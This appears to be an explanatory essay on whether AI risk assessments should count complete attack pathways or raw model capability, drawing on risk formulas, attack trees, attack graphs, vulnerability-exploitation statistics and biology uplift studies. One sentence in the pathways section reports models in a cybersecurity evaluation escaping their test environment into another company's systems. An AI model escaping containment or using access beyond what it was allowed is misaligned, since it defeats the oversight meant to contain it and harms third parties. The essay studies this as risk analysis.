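# Complete Attack Pathways or Raw Capability: What AI Risk Assessments Should Count

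## What an AI risk assessment can count

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI model could lead to, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers assess models before releasing them, and some laws now require this. Much of the evidence comes from tests of ability, in which an assessor gives the model a hard task, for instance in biology or computer hacking, and records whether it succeeds. People disagree about how much weight these results deserve, because a model may be able to do something dangerous without anyone being able to turn that ability into harm.

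In one biology experiment, people without expert training tried to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model (one of the most capable then available) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants attempted multistage work in a real laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), starts from the premise that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". It compares these two results and notes that the first is evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything. The comparison is rough because the participants did different tasks, a non-significant result is compatible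 with a modest effect, and models have improved a good deal since mid-2025. Still, someone can have a workable plan and be unable to carry it out, and an assessor then has to decide what to record about the model that helped write it.

### Hazards, actors and pathways

Safety engineers start from the hazard. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) follows an international standard and defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Chin treats a model's capability as the hazard, since the same biological skill could serve medical research or a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard slightly differently, as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Under that definition, an ability nobody uses is less obviously a hazard,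 so some of the disagreement over what to count is already present in the definitions.

Raw capability is what a model can do in a test, whether or not anyone could use that ability to cause harm. A model's performance varies with the prompts, tools and time that testers give it, so a low score may reflect a poor test.

A pathway is the sequence of steps from an actor's intent to a harm. The actor is whoever makes the attempt, which could be a lone novice, a state or, occasionally, the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A step is necessary if the attempt fails without it, and a pathway is complete when a real actor can carry out every necessary step.

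A step is feasible if a given actor can carry it out with the skill, money, time and access they have. CSIS pictures this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm comes within an actor's reach, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as expertise, materials or staff, and AI can add rungs to it. The same model may bring a harm within reach of a well-equipped laboratory but not of a novice. It can also help a lot with one requirement and not at all with another. For example, a propagandist can use AI to produce large amounts of text but still needs an audience that trusts the source.

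A bottleneck is a step that now stops most attempts, so making it easier raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, and both biology experiments were designed to measure it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. A model could provide a great deal of uplift but add little marginal risk if the step it helps with was never a bottleneck.

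### Risk as a sum over scenarios

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, a definition taken from another international standard. It also draws on Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into something an assessor can calculate. For each scenario they multiply how often someone starts the sequence of events, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. Adding up the scenarios gives the total:

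Risk = Σ (frequency of attempts × chance of success × harm if successful)

The result is an expected amount of harm over a period, such as dollars of damage a year from cyberattacks, whereas a test score isn't measured in units of harm.

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. A model can increase both by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried and by letting each actor try more often. If attempts become ten times as common and the chance of success stays the same, the risk is ten times as large. The companion paper on computer attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), therefore separates three kinds of uplift: a better chance of success, a larger volume of attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better defended targets. Tests of whether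 a model can do a hard task are most directly relevant to the chance of success and provide little information about how many people would want to use the model.

National security analysts often use a related formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat is intent times capability. Read literally, it gives zero risk for any ability, however great, that nobody intends to misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns against this reading because attackers adapt, weaknesses shift as defenders respond, and the factors influence one another. The formula is therefore better as a prompt for thinking than as an equation, and the same caution applies to the sum over scenarios.

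That sum also leaves out any scenario that no one has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, suggests that many current methods may in effect produce a lower bound on the risk.

### A pathway with four steps

Much of the dispute over what to count concerns the chance of success. Suppose an actor must complete four steps, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The attempt works only if every step does, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0225, or 2.25%. The table shows how a single change affects this figure.

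| Change | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.25% |
| Step 1 becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Step 3 rises to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.25% |
| Step 3 becomes impossible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| A second way past step 3 appears, with chance 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | about 10.4% |

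Perfecting the first step adds a quarter of a percentage point to the overall chance of success, while raising the third step to 0.5 makes success five times as likely. Changing one step multiplies the total by the ratio of that step's new chance to its old one. Improving a step that already works nine times in ten can therefore multiply the total by at most about 1.1, whereas improving a step that works one time in ten could multiply it by as much as ten. So a model with a perfect score on a test of step 1 might look alarming but change almost nothing, and it would matter far less than a model with a mediocre score on step 3.

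If any step in an attack pathway has zero chance of success, so does the whole pathway, however capable the model is at the other steps. The view that risk assessments should count only complete pathways rests on this reasoning.

In the last row, the third step is as hard as ever, but the actor has found a way around it that works 40% of the time. The chance that both routes fail is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the chance that at least one works is 0.46, and the chance of completing the whole pathway rises to about 10.4%. That increase is nearly as large as the one from making the step itself easier. If the third step had been impossible, the detour would have raised the total from zero to 9%. An estimate of zero is therefore only as reliable as the assessor's knowledge of the ways around the obstacle. Murray and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when modellers break a broad step into specific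 routes, they will inevitably miss some that an expert's overall guess might have taken into account. Security teams map alternative routes with attack trees and attack graphs.

All of these figures assume that the steps are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, and that the detour works or fails regardless of the original route. Real steps are seldom independent. Multiplying is still correct if each number is the chance of passing a step given that the actor has passed the earlier ones, but testing a step in isolation doesn't measure that chance. Suppose that the one actor in ten who gets past step 3 does so through a skill that also guarantees step 4. The chance of completing every step is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.0, or 4.5%, which is double the original figure, even though each step, tested separately on all actors, could look as hard as before.

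Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption of independence "rarely justified" for AI, since a model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so a new model will probably make more than one step easier. If it halved the chance of failure at every step, the four chances of success would become 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.75, and the whole pathway would succeed about 29% of the time, roughly thirteen times as often as before. If the fourth step depended on materials that no model can supply, its chance would stay at 0.5 and the pathway would succeed about 20% of the time.

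### What to measure, what to call a risk, and when to act

People who argue about whether raw capability "counts" often mean different things by the word. They may be asking what an assessor should measure, what should be called a risk, or what should trigger safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. An assessor can give raw capability a large role in answering one of these questions and a small role in answering another.

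What to measure depends partly on how much work each option takes. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes several options. A developer can check whether a new model scores below an older one already judged safe, which requires little more than standard tests. It can test the model for a particular skill whose lack, experts believe, is holding attackers back. Or it can have people work through a long stretch of a simulated threat, with and without the model, and compare how far they get. The simulation comes closest to observing a pathway, but it needs human participants and takes much longer.

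Specialists in risk modelling largely agree that capability is not itself risk. Touzet and colleagues hold that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. Jackson and colleagues take the same view. Both groups are right if risk means probability combined with severity, because a test score alone provides neither. A developer could accept this and still use a capability test to decide when to add safeguards. Similarly, a highway authority bars heavy lorries from an old bridge because it can check their weight before they cross, even though weight is not the same thing as the risk of collapse.

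The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes companies doing roughly this in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Forum considers these frameworks especially suited to dangers with a credible pathway to extreme harm and a heightened marginal risk, so the pathway matters for what a framework covers. Capability matters for when the company has to act. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. A separate threshold governs whether the model is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. Requiring a credible pathway is also less strict than requiring a complete one, because the Forum allows that a pathway can be credible even if it is unlikely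 to occur, and does not require an actual actor who could carry out every step today.

The purpose of an assessment also affects how cautious its estimates should be. Jackson and colleagues note that setting or enforcing a limit on risk may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Deciding which safeguard to work on first may need only a lower bound or a rough sense of direction. An estimate good enough for choosing between two safeguards could therefore be inadequate for declaring a model safe.

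There are three main positions on what an AI risk assessment should count. Under the narrowest, it should count a harm only when some actual actor can complete every step needed to cause it. Under a broader position, it should also count raw capability, on the grounds that assessors overlook routes to harm and that a missing step may become possible after the model is in use. Under an intermediate position, assessors should measure the bottlenecks and judge a model by how much it eases them, even if other steps remain out of reach.

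## How security teams decide which weaknesses an attacker can reach

Computer security teams have long faced a similar choice about what to count. A large organisation's machines can contain thousands of known flaws, too many to fix at once, and most give an attacker little on their own. Security teams therefore look at reachability, or whether an attacker can get from a given starting point, such as the public internet, to a given weakness or target. They work this out by mapping attack paths, the sequences of steps an attacker could take through the network.

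### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it into ways of achieving it. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) places attack trees among the methods that developed from threat trees, in which an analyst starts with a feared event and works back to its causes. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explained the idea to programmers with the example of a safe.

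The goal at the top of the tree is to open the safe. Below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner through bribery, threats, blackmail or eavesdropping. These alternatives meet at OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. For eavesdropping to work, the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. Those two steps meet at an AND node, where every branch must succeed.

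The simplest way to use the tree is to mark each action at the bottom as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's illustration, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Marking the tree this way is the same as asking whether a pathway is complete.

Schneier then replaces the yes-or-no marks with invented costs.

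| Way of opening the safe | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Cut it open | $10,000 |
| Bribe the owner | $20,000 |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 |
| Threaten the owner | $60,000 |
| Eavesdrop on the owner | $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000 |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 |
| Blackmail the owner | $100,000 |
| Install the safe badly | $100,000 |

The cost of each node in the tree is calculated from the costs of its branches. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, so eavesdropping costs $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose. Getting the combination from the owner therefore costs $20,000, the price of the bribe. Learning the combination by any means also costs $20,000, because finding it written down costs more. Opening the safe costs $10,000, because cutting it open is the cheapest method.

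The cheapest attack depends on the attacker. Someone without special equipment can't cut the safe open, so their cheapest option is the $20,000 bribe. Schneier then supposes that the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise and won't take less than $80,000. The cheapest attack without special equipment now costs $60,000, presumably to hire thugs to make the threats. The bribe costs four times as much as before, but opening the safe costs only three times as much, because the attacker switches to another branch. The pay rise makes no difference to an attacker with cutting equipment, who can still cut the safe open.

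Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. The tree contained attacks much easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the user types. People who worried about PGP usually focused on the length of its encryption keys, but longer keys would not stop these easier attacks. By the same reasoning, an attacker who became much better at breaking encryption would gain little against PGP as long as the easier attacks still worked.

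An attack tree's usefulness is limited by the list of attacks in it. Schneier suggests trying to think of every attack, giving the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating the process, perhaps for months. He concedes that there is always a chance of missing one, and that the tree's values will change as attacks become easier.

### From trees to graphs

Networks are harder to draw as trees, because an attacker can return to a machine they have already used. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) describes an attacker who starts at one machine, hops to two others and returns to the first with greater privileges. The fault trees that safety engineers use can't represent such a loop. Scanning tools of the time listed the flaws on each machine but didn't check whether all the conditions for a complete attack held, or whether several flaws together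 were worse than each alone.

Phillips and Swiler proposed an attack graph in which each point is a stage of an attack, such as having an ordinary user's access to a certain machine, and each arrow is an action that takes the attacker from one stage to another. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can carry it out, and effects, which may satisfy the preconditions of the next action.

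Their design needs three inputs: a library of attack steps with the conditions for each, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills, tools and access. Software can then work backwards from the target. In their small example, the target is a user account on machine M. One way to get into it is to sit down at M, but this attacker has no physical access there, so the software rules that out. Another way is to log in from machine A or B, which M trusts. The attacker does have physical access to B, so the software finds a route through B.

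Each arrow can also carry a chance of success, a time or a cost, which depends on the attacker. A business might accept a fairly high chance that a national intelligence service could break in, but only a small chance that an average criminal could. Phillips and Swiler generally leave out arrows with zero probability. This keeps the graph small, but it also leaves out actions beyond the assumed attacker's skill. If attackers later get better tools, somebody has to change the attacker profile and redraw the graph.

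The method was more a proposal than a finished tool. Phillips and Swiler hadn't yet generated a graph of realistic size, which turned out to be difficult. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of every path by which an attacker can achieve the goal. At the time, specialist teams drew these graphs by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) automated the work with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can get into and checks whether any break a given rule. Here the rule is that the attacker never reaches the target, so every way of breaking it is an attack path.

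The trouble is the number of states. A network described by 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the attacker controls a given machine, has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. With 40 conditions, it has about a trillion.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) avoids this problem by assuming that no later action takes away what an attacker has gained, so the attacker never needs to backtrack. The analyst can then start with what the attacker has, add the effects of every action whose preconditions hold, and repeat until a round adds nothing new, without considering every combination of conditions. Each round except the last adds at least one condition, so a network with 40 conditions needs at most 40 rounds that add anything.

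A real attack may crash the machine that the next step needs, or set off an alarm that leads the defenders to shut the attacker out. Ignoring such setbacks is usually the cautious choice, because it can add routes that would fail in practice but can't hide a route that would appear in a model that included them. This holds as long as actions only require the attacker to have things, and never to lack them.

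MulVAL, a tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel described in a 2005 paper of the same name, applied this sort of reasoning to real software. It combines machine-readable reports of flaws and descriptions of the network with general rules. One rule might be that an attacker who can connect to a program with a certain kind of flaw gains that program's privileges. Once MulVAL had the data, it could analyse networks of thousands of machines in seconds. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a breach of the security policy, which the administrators then fixed. It could analyse 84% of the flaws in one database of reports for the Red Hat operating system.

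### A network of three machines

Suppose a small company has a public web server, a staff laptop and a payroll database. The payroll staff work directly on the database machine, but an old project left a connection from the web server to the database. An attacker on the internet wants control of the database. The table lists every action in the company's attack graph, with an invented chance of success for each.

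| Action | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploit a flaw in the web server | A connection from the internet; an unfixed flaw | Control of the web server | 0.3 |
| 2. Trick an employee | An employee who opens a malicious file | Control of the laptop | 0.6 |
| 3. Log in from the laptop to the web server | Control of the laptop; a saved password | Control of the web server | 0.8 |
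| 4. Exploit a flaw in the database | Control of the web server; the old connection; an unfixed flaw | Control of the database | 0.5 |

The search begins with an attacker who has only an internet connection. In the first round, actions 1 and 2 are possible, so the attacker could gain the web server and the laptop. In the second round, action 4 becomes possible, so the attacker could gain the database. The attacker could reach the database through actions 1 and 4 or through actions 2, 3 and 4.

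The route with more steps is more likely to work. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, compared with 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the other. On a large network, software can find the most likely route without calculating the probability of every one. Phillips and Swiler convert each step's chance of success *p* into a length, −log *p*. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely route is also the shortest, and standard route-finding methods will find it. Using natural logarithms, the two routes here have lengths of about 1.43 and 1.90. Because the probabilities are only estimates, Phillips and Swiler recommend looking at all the routes that are nearly as short as the best one. An action that many of them share is probably a weak point.

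If the company fixes the flaw in the web server, the attacker can no longer take action 1 but can still go through the laptop. If it instead trains its staff so well that action 2 never works, the attacker can still go through the web server. Removing the old connection blocks action 4, which both routes need. The attacker may still take over both machines but can't get from either of them to the database, even though the flaw in the database is as serious as before.

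Sheyner and Wing (2004), in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, treat this choice as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every route. Here one measure is enough. If the company needed the old connection and couldn't fix the database, it would have to take two measures, blocking action 1 and either action 2 or action 3. No known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case when graphs are large, so Sheyner and Wing use standard methods that approximate it.

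The shared step also affects the overall chance of a break-in. Action 1 has a 0.7 chance of failing and the laptop route to the web server has a 0.52 chance of failing, so the attacker's chance of controlling the server is 1 − (0.7 × 0.52) = 0.636. Multiplying this by the 0.5 for action 4 gives an overall chance of about 32%. Fixing the web server's flaw would lower this only to 24%, while removing the connection would lower it to zero, at least for the network in the table.

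### Whether a program ever runs the flawed code

The same kind of search works inside a single program. Most software includes libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote, and those libraries often depend on other libraries. When someone finds a flaw in a library, every product that includes that library may appear to have the flaw. But a program often uses only a small part of a library and may never run the flawed part.

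To check whether a flawed function is reachable, an analyst builds a call graph, a map of which pieces of code can call which others. A search then follows the calls from the program's starting point. If they lead to the flawed function, it is reachable. Otherwise, the flaw is in the product but may have no effect.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem*, tested how much difference this makes. They gathered about 3 million recent packages from Maven, a large repository of Java software, worked out all their direct and indirect dependencies, and searched the call graphs for flawed code. About a third of the packages counted as vulnerable only because of indirect dependencies, but fewer than 1% had a chain of calls leading to the flawed code. A tool that only read dependency lists would therefore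 flag more than thirty packages for every one in which the search found a chain.

Even a chain of calls doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw, since the attacker may have no way to send it harmful input. The search can also miss chains, because some programs decide which code to call only while they are running, and a call graph built in advance may omit those calls. Many of the packages are themselves libraries, which other developers may use in ways that the study's search didn't cover.

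Suppliers can share the results of such checks in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which lists a product's status for a particular flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published five standard reasons for choosing "not affected", each of which can stop being true.

| Standard reason | What it means | What could undo it |
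|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the library | A later version adds it |
| Vulnerable code not present | The product contains the library without the flawed part | An update brings in the flawed part |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The flawed code is there, but the product never runs it | A new feature calls it |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code runs, but an attacker can't influence it in the way an attack needs | The product starts to pass outside input to it |
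| Inline mitigations already exist | Protection inside the product stops the attack | Someone finds a way around the protection |

The first two reasons are fairly easy to confirm by checking what is in the product. The other three depend on how the product behaves, so an outsider has to trust the supplier's analysis or repeat it.

### Severity, prediction and evidence of attacks

Few teams can draw a full graph of everything they run, and many rely on simpler filters. The oldest in common use is a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how hard it is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether a particular organisation's copy of the software is reachable, and in that respect it resembles a test of raw capability.

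The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that an attacker anywhere will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores. To compare the two systems, it took the scores of about 139,000 flaws on 1 October 2023 and checked which flaws attackers exploited over the following 30 days.

| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of chosen flaws that attackers exploited | Share of exploited flaws that the rule caught |
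|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS estimate of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

The EPSS rule requires about a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule, and most of that work goes into fixing flaws that attackers exploit. But it missed more than a third of the exploited flaws, while the CVSS rule missed less than a fifth. A team that could fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would be safer doing so. The comparison also relies on detected attacks, so it is weak evidence about rare, carefully hidden ones.

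A third filter is a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA has kept one, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, since 2021. An earlier directive required federal agencies to fix the flaws in the catalogue by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that combines evidence of attacks with reachability to set deadlines for fixing flaws (CISA, 2026). The deadlines depend on four factors: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. CyberScoop reports that a flaw meeting all four criteria needs fixing within three days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on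 Risk* notes that CISA issued the directive partly because AI was increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time available to fix them.

Under this directive, a flaw stays in the assessment even if an attacker can't reach it from outside. Agencies may put off lower-risk flaws, so reachability mostly determines the order in which they fix them. If an agency misjudges a flaw, it may still have time to fix it.

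### How many flaws attackers use

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. That is more than double the 48,150 that another tally gives for all of 2025. Researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to VulnCheck's account in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has remained stable (Cornelißen, 2026). Its catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026.

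*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis by Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), finds that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. Before June 2026, Microsoft's monthly security updates covered about 100 flaws on average. The October update covered 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of them by the time of release, according to figures from Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Two Talos researchers summed it up as "Disclosure does not equal weaponization." In July, VulnCheck put the exploited share of AI-discovered flaws at about 1%, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

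These numbers are good evidence that the ability to find flaws doesn't translate into attacks at anything close to one for one, but the 1.4% itself is less reliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without affecting the number attackers use. A flaw also enters the exploited count only when a catalogue first lists it, which may be long after the attacks began. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that VulnCheck and GitHub, a large code-hosting site, had been filling in old records, which inflates the total further.

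Counts of exploited flaws vary even more. For the first eight months of 2026, Zero Day Clock found 674 new listings across several catalogues, while Google found 141 exploited flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google counted only flaws that had also become public during that period.

Catalogues can miss attacks that are already under way. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, in seven countries. Over 23 days it recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). An agency that looked only at the catalogue would have treated all eight as unexploited. Even so, the case fits the broader pattern that few published flaws are attacked, since more than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public that month and the decoys recorded attacks on only six of them.

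If attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, they exploit twice as many. Talos found a smaller increase, with additions to CISA's catalogue rising 37% while published flaws rose 105%. Google's count reached 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST predicted about 66,000 published flaws for the year, which APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes as more than 46% above their original forecast. They expected the number of flaws needing urgent attention to stay flat. But the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the figures from Talos and Google suggest that the number needing urgent attention has grown too.

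Many of the flaws in the count are also very new. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers may therefore still exploit some of the flaws published in October and November, which could raise the final share for 2026. Other companies measure much shorter delays. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The figures probably differ because the companies track different flaws and count the days differently. On either measure, an assessment of which flaws attackers use can be out of date within weeks.

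The share of flaws that are exploited also reflects what attackers have chosen to do, not everything they could do. A criminal who can already get in through one flaw has little reason to learn to use others. If defenders fixed the flaws that are easy to exploit, or if AI made the harder ones easier, some neglected flaws could become worth the effort. Google's researchers think attackers may already be using AI to develop working attacks on newly fixed flaws before everyone has installed the fix.

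### Why a search can miss a path

A path in an attack graph gives a defender a specific reason to worry, provided the records behind it are correct. If the graph contains no path, one may still exist, because the result holds only for the flaws, connections and attackers in the graph.

Unknown flaws are the most obvious gap in attack graphs, and the surge in reported flaws in 2026 gives some idea of its size. Talos attributes much of that surge to AI searching through old code, so many of the flaws already existed in 2025. Attack graphs couldn't include them then because nobody had reported them. Some networks that appeared to have no path to an important machine in 2025 must have had one.

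The graph can also omit paths if the network records are incomplete. Phillips and Swiler expected that updating a network's description by hand would be tedious and error-prone, and they did not try to model human behaviour. The three-machine company might have forgotten about its old connection because nobody used it any more. The graph would then have left out action 4 and shown no path to the database, even though the attacker still had two paths.

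Networks also change after someone has drawn the graph. Suppose the company removes the old connection, then a few months later grants a manager's request for access to the payroll database from the laptop. An attacker who tricks an employee can now go straight from the laptop to the database, even though neither has a new flaw.

Security teams can easily miss attack paths that combine minor flaws. One flaw might reveal only the names of internal accounts, and another might let someone who is already logged in read a file they shouldn't. Each deserves a low score, but the first could help an attacker log in, and the second could then expose a password for a more important machine. Finding such combinations was one of the original purposes of attack graphs, but a graph can't show this path if the team discards every low-scoring flaw beforehand to keep the graph manageable. Teams are more tempted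 to do this as the number of reports grows. Since October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have handled reports of low and medium severity in public and more serious ones in private. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were below the "high" level. Public handling lets more people help with fixes, but it also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix is ready.

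Defenders can strengthen a negative result by testing it against flaws that nobody has found yet. MulVAL lets an administrator add a hypothetical flaw to any program and see whether a path appears. The three-machine company can block action 4 by fixing the flaw in the database or by removing the old connection, and the search finds no path after either change. When the company then adds a second, hypothetical flaw to the database, the path returns if the company only fixed the first flaw. If it removed the connection, there is still no path, because the attacker can't connect to the database. Removing the connection is therefore safer, provided that the company's list of connections is complete.

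## The case for counting only complete and feasible pathways

In the network of three machines, removing an old connection left the database flaw as serious as ever, but the attacker could no longer reach it. Some researchers think assessors should judge an AI model's abilities the same way. They argue that a model can be very good at one dangerous task and still add little risk, because the people who would misuse it still can't complete the other steps.

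This view has a strict and a moderate version, which share most of their argument. In the strict version, an incomplete pathway counts for nothing, so a high test score stays out of the risk assessment until a real actor can carry out all the remaining steps. In the moderate version, an incomplete pathway counts for less than a complete one, and the harder the remaining steps are, the less it counts.

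### Harm needs every step

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument most plainly, using the case of biology. It reviews the public research on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely, and describes a chain that runs from a malicious intention through an idea, biological data and a physical agent to testing and release. Someone who gets help with the early stages harms nobody unless they also complete the late ones. The paper says that "access to biological knowledge is only one part of a biorisk chain," and most of the research it found had tested only that part.

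In the earliest study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies added one. The research organisation RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Neither found that access to a model made a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not publish enough detail to show whether it was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

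Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. This is out of date as a finding about planning, because in the later experiment on writing virology protocols, people with a frontier model did far better than people with only the internet. But the argument about the chain would apply even to a model that planned perfectly.

One objection is that an assessor who has a sophisticated weapon in mind may list steps that a cruder attack doesn't need. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) makes this point in *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. Past bioterrorists who succeeded used technically simple methods. In 1984, for example, members of a sect made hundreds of people ill by contaminating restaurant food. An attacker who would settle for something similar can skip large-scale production and advanced delivery systems.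 TAB thinks AI tools could matter a good deal for such attacks.

Defenders of the pathway view can reply that assessors should analyze a simple attack as its own chain. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recommend that assessors begin by specifying the form of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might try and with what resources. They complain that researchers often group different threats under a heading such as "cybersecurity". Separate chains answer the objection for attacks somebody has thought of, but not for unlisted pathways, which are a main reason for also counting raw capability.

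### Skill at one step when another still blocks

The second premise is that getting better at one step of an attack changes little while another step remains out of reach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this premise to biology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. AI may make information easier to get, they write, but an attacker must still obtain materials, access specialised equipment and apply practical know-how.

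OpenAI reasoned similarly when it assessed o1, its 2024 model. According to Peppin and colleagues, the company found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but rated the risk as limited because the model gave experts no new knowledge and non-experts would still lack hands-on laboratory skills.

Some history supports the premise. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its attempted biological attacks, at least six between 1990 and 1995, all failed. Islamic State at its peak spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons without producing a usable biological weapon. Sørensen argues that neither group failed for lack of information. Both cases predate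 models that can guide someone through practical work, and researchers dispute how much of this tacit knowledge a model can now replace.

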